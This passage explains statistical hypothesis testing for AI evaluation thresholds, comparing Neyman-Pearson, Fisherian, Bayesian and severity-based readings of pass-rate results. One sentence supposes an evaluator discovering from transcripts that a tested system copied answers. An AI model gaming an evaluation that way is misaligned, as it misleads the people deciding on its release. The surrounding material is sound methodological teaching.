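In general, if a share b of the systems exceeds the threshold, the share of rejections that are correct is

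b · power / [b · power + (1 − b) · α].

The share b is the base rate, and it matters a great deal:

| Systems above the threshold | Correct rejections in 1,000 tests | False rejections | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 1% | 8 | about 50 | 14% |

In every row, the test rejects only 5% of the true null hypotheses, as designed. When few systems exceed the threshold, lowering α increases the share of rejections that are correct more than raising the power does. If 10% of systems exceed the threshold, perfect power would raise that share only from 64% to 69%, while lowering α to 1% at the same power would raise it to 90%. For a threshold of 50% and a true pass rate of 70%, the stricter test needs about 60 attempts instead of 37.

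The same arithmetic applies to a below-threshold test that clears systems for release. If 10% of systems are dangerous, with rates exactly at the threshold, the evaluator clears 720 safe systems and 5 dangerous ones. If 90% are dangerous, the evaluator clears 80 safe systems and 45 dangerous ones. So a clearance may become less reliable as AI systems become more capable, even if the test stays the same, because a larger share of them may be dangerous.

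The verdict also doesn't show how strong the result was. Suppose 10% of systems have a true pass rate of 70% and the rest have a rate of 50%. The probability that the tested system is one of the better ones is 57% after 15 passes in 20, 88% after 17, and 99% after 20. The test rejects in all three cases. The Bayesian statistician James Berger notes that Neyman, having fixed α at 5%, would report 5% whichever result he got. According to Bartlett, the philosopher Ian Hacking argued for this reason that the type I error probability and the power are valuable for choosing a test before the trial, but not necessarily the right way to assess the result afterwards.

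Evaluators rarely know the base rate. A new system might be grouped with all language models, with the largest ones, or with its developer's last three, and each group could have a different base rate. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *The testing of statistical hypotheses in relation to probabilities a priori*, looked for statements that would hold whatever the prior probabilities were. The cap on type I errors is one such statement, since it holds in every row of the table.

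In a 2019 blog post, *Statistical Concepts in Their Relation to Reality*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo criticizes people who treat tests as screening devices and concentrate on error rates across science. Her criticism is fair when a system has no obvious comparison group, but less convincing for a regulator who screens dozens of similar models a year and can follow up on the ones it cleared.

### Fisher's objection

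Fisher thought that Neyman's approach belonged in industry. In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction* (1955), he argued that people who treated significance tests as "some kind of acceptance procedure" had misunderstood them. He blamed three phrases: "repeated sampling from the same population", "errors of the second kind" and "inductive behavior".

An inspector has to decide what to do with each lot in a stream of similar ones. NIST says the main purpose of acceptance sampling is to decide whether to accept a lot, not to estimate its quality. A scientist usually has one experiment and wants to learn from it. Lehmann (1993), in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses*, quotes a later book in which Fisher called the long-run calculation "absurdly academic" and wrote that no scientist rejects hypotheses at the same fixed level year after year and in all circumstances.

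Fisher also objected that nobody can calculate the probability of a type II error from the null hypothesis alone. Neyman agreed, but replied that a scientist who designs an experiment has at least a rough idea of the alternatives, which makes the calculation possible.

He added that Fisher needed the calculation himself. Fisher and his colleagues had recommended agricultural trials with three replications or fewer. They had also advised researchers to analyse the results as if two fertilisers did not interact when the test found no significant interaction. Neyman had shown in 1935 that, with three replications, type II errors could make misleading results far more frequent than the significance level suggested.

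### Neyman's reply: inductive behaviour

Neyman (1957), in *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*, takes an example from Fisher's textbook. Fisher had tested whether mice with different coat colours appeared in the same proportions in four kinds of cross. The p-value was below 0.01, and he concluded that the departures were "not fortuitous". Neyman objected that nobody can deduce this, because chance alone produces such a p-value about 1% of the time. In his view, Fisher had decided, by an act of will, to behave from then on as if the departures were real. Neyman called this adjustment of behaviour to observations "inductive behavior".

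Such decisions depend on consequences as well as beliefs. Neyman was convinced that his holiday flight would not crash, but he bought insurance anyway. He thought Fisher's use of 0.01 was too automatic, because the level should depend on how serious the consequences of each error would be. Fisher and Neyman were each accusing the other of following a mechanical rule. Lehmann points out that Fisher recommended a standard level, while Neyman and Pearson did not.

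Pearson did not share all of Neyman's views. In his 1955 reply, *Statistical Concepts in Their Relation to Reality*, he agreed with Fisher that a test in science is "a means of learning", and he left the defence of inductive behaviour to Neyman. In a 1974 letter that Mayo quotes, he regretted that people had concentrated, often "to an absurd extent", on behavioural interpretations. Mayo (1992) builds on Pearson's view that error probabilities help researchers learn from the experiment at hand.

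Lehmann considers the two theories complementary in their main practical aspects. For threshold tests, the choice between them depends on how the result will be used. Neyman's reading suits a regulator who applies one published rule to every model, because the regulator makes many decisions and has to accept their combined error rate. Fisher's suits research on whether a model does better than guessing, because nobody has to act on that result alone and other researchers will want the p-value to weigh with other evidence.

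The release of a single system falls between these cases. The developer has to act, as Neyman said, but a low error rate across other evaluations does little to help if this verdict is wrong. Bartlett gives the example of a train driver who sees a large obstruction on the line. The driver brakes rather than reasoning that ignoring such obstructions would be right on most occasions. Similarly, an evaluator who finds from the transcripts that the system copied the answers should discard the rejection, even if the rule is rarely wrong in the long run.

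### The Bayesian answer

To find the probability that this system's true pass rate exceeds the threshold, an evaluator needs a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible rate was before the test. The evaluator multiplies the prior by the likelihood, pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, and rescales the product to have a total area of 1, which gives the posterior distribution.

With a uniform prior on the true pass rate p, the posterior after 15 passes in 20 is proportional to p¹⁵(1 − p)⁵. Someone who started with this prior should now think there is a 1.33% chance that the true rate is 50% or lower.

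The p-value for the same result is 0.0207. This is also the posterior probability that the true rate is below 50%, but under a prior proportional to 1/p, which makes the posterior proportional to p¹⁴(1 − p)⁵. To see why, suppose again that each attempt draws a random number between 0 and 1 and passes if the number is below the true rate. At a true rate of 50%, 15 or more of the 20 attempts pass exactly when the 15th smallest number is below 0.5. For that number to be near u, 14 numbers must be smaller and five larger, so its density is proportional to u¹⁴(1 − u)⁵. The posterior has the same density, so it gives the same probability of a value below 50%.

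The prior 1/p is improper, meaning its total area is infinite. It rises steeply as the rate approaches zero, so it favours the null hypothesis in an above-threshold test. A prior proportional to 1/(1 − p) favours high rates and gives 0.0059. The uniform prior gives the average of the two, which is also the mid-p value for a threshold of 50%.

These priors express little information. Suppose the evaluator had earlier seen a very similar system pass 9 of 18 attempts, and gave those attempts the same weight as the new ones. The probability that the rate is 50% or lower would then be 5.4%.

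### When do the two approaches agree?

Casella and Roger Berger (1987), in *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem*, answered this for a broad class of problems. They considered a single positive observation from a symmetric distribution that has a monotone likelihood ratio and is centred on an unknown value. The null hypothesis is that this value is zero or less.

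If the prior is symmetric about zero and has a single peak there, the posterior probability of the null hypothesis cannot be lower than the p-value, but a flat enough prior brings it as close to the p-value as we like. Pass rates do not meet these conditions exactly, which is why the uniform prior could give a posterior probability of 0.0133 when the p-value was 0.0207. The posterior probability and the p-value are closer in large samples.

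The approaches disagree if the prior puts positive probability on a single value. Casella and Berger's example is a normal observation with a p-value of 0.05. If half the prior probability is at exactly zero, the posterior probability of zero is at least 21%, however the evaluator spreads the other half over positive values. Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, had found similar gaps between p-values and posterior probabilities in two-sided tests and concluded that p-values can be highly misleading. Casella and Berger replied that such a prior is not impartial, because putting the null hypothesis's half entirely at zero favours the null hypothesis more than any other way of spreading that half over zero and the negative values.

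For pass rates, whether the prior should have a lump at the threshold depends on where the threshold comes from. A model that guesses between two options has a true rate of exactly 50%, so a lump at 50% is reasonable. If half the prior probability is at 50%, 15 correct answers in 20 leave at least a 6.8% probability that the model is guessing, over three times the p-value. But if a regulator chose 50% as a safety threshold, a lump there would be odd, because there is no reason to expect a system's rate to be exactly 50%.

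Very low thresholds cause a different problem. After 299 attempts with no passes, the p-value for a threshold of 1% is just under 0.05. The probability that the true rate is at least 1% depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior | Probability that the rate is at least 1% |
|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 100% | 4.9% |
| Half spread evenly below 1%, half spread evenly above | 0.05% |
| Half at exactly 0.5%, half at exactly 1% | 18% |

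The second prior gives such a low figure because it spreads the unsafe half over rates up to 100%, most of which would almost certainly have produced passes. Casella and Berger also note that if one side of the prior stays fixed while the other becomes increasingly spread out, the posterior probability of the null hypothesis can approach 0 or 1. An evaluator who reports a posterior probability to people with different interests should therefore report it under several priors, including one that a sceptic would accept.

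### Nine heads and three tails

An experimenter tests whether a coin favours heads and gets nine heads and three tails. If the plan was to toss it 12 times, the p-value is the probability that a fair coin gives at least nine heads in 12 tosses, which is 299/4,096 or 0.073. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the p-value is the probability of needing 12 or more tosses, which is the probability of at most two tails in the first 11. That is 67/2,048 or 0.033. So the same tosses lead to rejection at the 5% level under the second plan but not the first.

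The objection is that the experimenter's intentions shouldn't change what the tosses show about the coin. The probability of the data is 220p⁹(1 − p)³ under the first plan and 55p⁹(1 − p)³ under the second. The factors 220 and 55 cancel when we compare two values of p, so under either plan the data are, for example, 4.5 times as probable at p = 0.7 as at p = 0.5. According to the likelihood principle, two results with proportional likelihoods give the same evidence about p. Bayesian answers satisfy this principle as long as the prior does not depend on the plan. With a uniform prior, the probability that the coin does not favour heads is 0.046 under either plan.

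The p-value violates the principle because it also includes the probabilities of results that did not occur, such as 12 heads in 12 tosses or 20 heads before the third tail. The plan determines which of these results were possible.

Statisticians who rely on error probabilities reply that the plan affects how often a method misleads people. Mayo (2018), in *Deconstructing the N-P versus Fisher Debates*, argues that every sample is improbable in some respect, so researchers need protection against reading too much into it, either from prior probabilities or from the procedure's error probabilities. Someone who tests after every attempt and stops at the first rejection is much more likely to reject a true hypothesis, but the likelihood function does not show this.

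The coin is a poor case for settling the dispute, because neither plan is designed to mislead. If a developer runs the attempts and outsiders must rely on the verdict, the stopping plan should count, since the developer may have chosen a favourable moment to stop. Someone who only wants to update their own beliefs can ignore the plan if their prior is sound. The sequential test that rejects when the likelihood ratio reaches 20 partly satisfies both sides, because it uses only the likelihoods and keeps the probability of a false rejection at or below 5% under any stopping plan. Here the likelihood ratio for 70% against 50% is 4.5, so the test would not reject under either plan.

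### Severity

Mayo proposes a way to use error probabilities after the data are in. On her account, a claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false.

Suppose the test does not reject after x passes, and the evaluator wants to claim that the true rate is below some value p₁. The severity of this claim is the probability of more than x passes if the true rate were p₁. For 20 attempts:

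| Claim about the true rate | Severity after 8 passes | After 12 passes | After 14 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 60% | 94% | 42% | 13% |
| below 70% | 99% | 77% | 42% |
| below 80% | over 99.9% | 97% | 80% |
| below 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |

With a threshold of 50%, none of these results leads to rejection. But 12 passes are good evidence that the true rate is below 80%, though poor evidence that it is below 60%. At 14 passes, the highest count that does not lead to rejection, the severity equals the power of the test because the next count, 15, is the critical value. Lower counts give more support to the same claims.

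In 1956, Neyman listed a similar application of power, deciding whether a failure to reject could count as any sort of "confirmation". A year later, he wrote that if a test would often miss an important difference, the right conclusion is that the experiment was too small to support a definite attitude.

An evaluator can also use severity to avoid reading too much into a rejection. After 15 passes, the claim that the true rate is above 50% has a severity of 97.9%, because a system with a true rate of 50% would get fewer than 15 passes 97.9% of the time. The claim that the true rate is above 70% has a severity of only 58%.

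The calculation is not new. After 12 passes, the 95% upper confidence bound was 78.3%, which is also the rate at which the severity reaches 95%. Mayo's contribution is the argument that severity measures how well this particular test checked the claim. Severity is not the probability that the claim is true, because it does not take base rates into account. If nearly all systems of the same kind pass more than 80% of attempts, the claim that this one is below 80% could have a severity of 97% and still be doubtful.

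### Why observed power adds nothing

Some researchers instead judge a failure to reject by calculating the test's power at the observed pass rate. Here is this "observed power" for three results that do not reject a threshold of 50%.

| Passes in 20 | p-value | Observed power | Severity of "below 70%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.588 | 2.1% | 95% |
| 12 | 0.252 | 12.6% | 77% |
| 14 | 0.058 | 41.6% | 42% |

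Once the number of attempts, the threshold and α are fixed, the number of passes determines both the p-value and the observed power, so the observed power adds no information beyond the p-value.

Observed power can also mislead. High power at a rate chosen beforehand makes a failure to reject more informative, so a researcher might treat high observed power the same way. Fourteen passes would then seem to support a true rate of 50% or less better than ten passes do, although they support it less. Severity avoids this error because it keeps the claimed rate fixed while the count changes.
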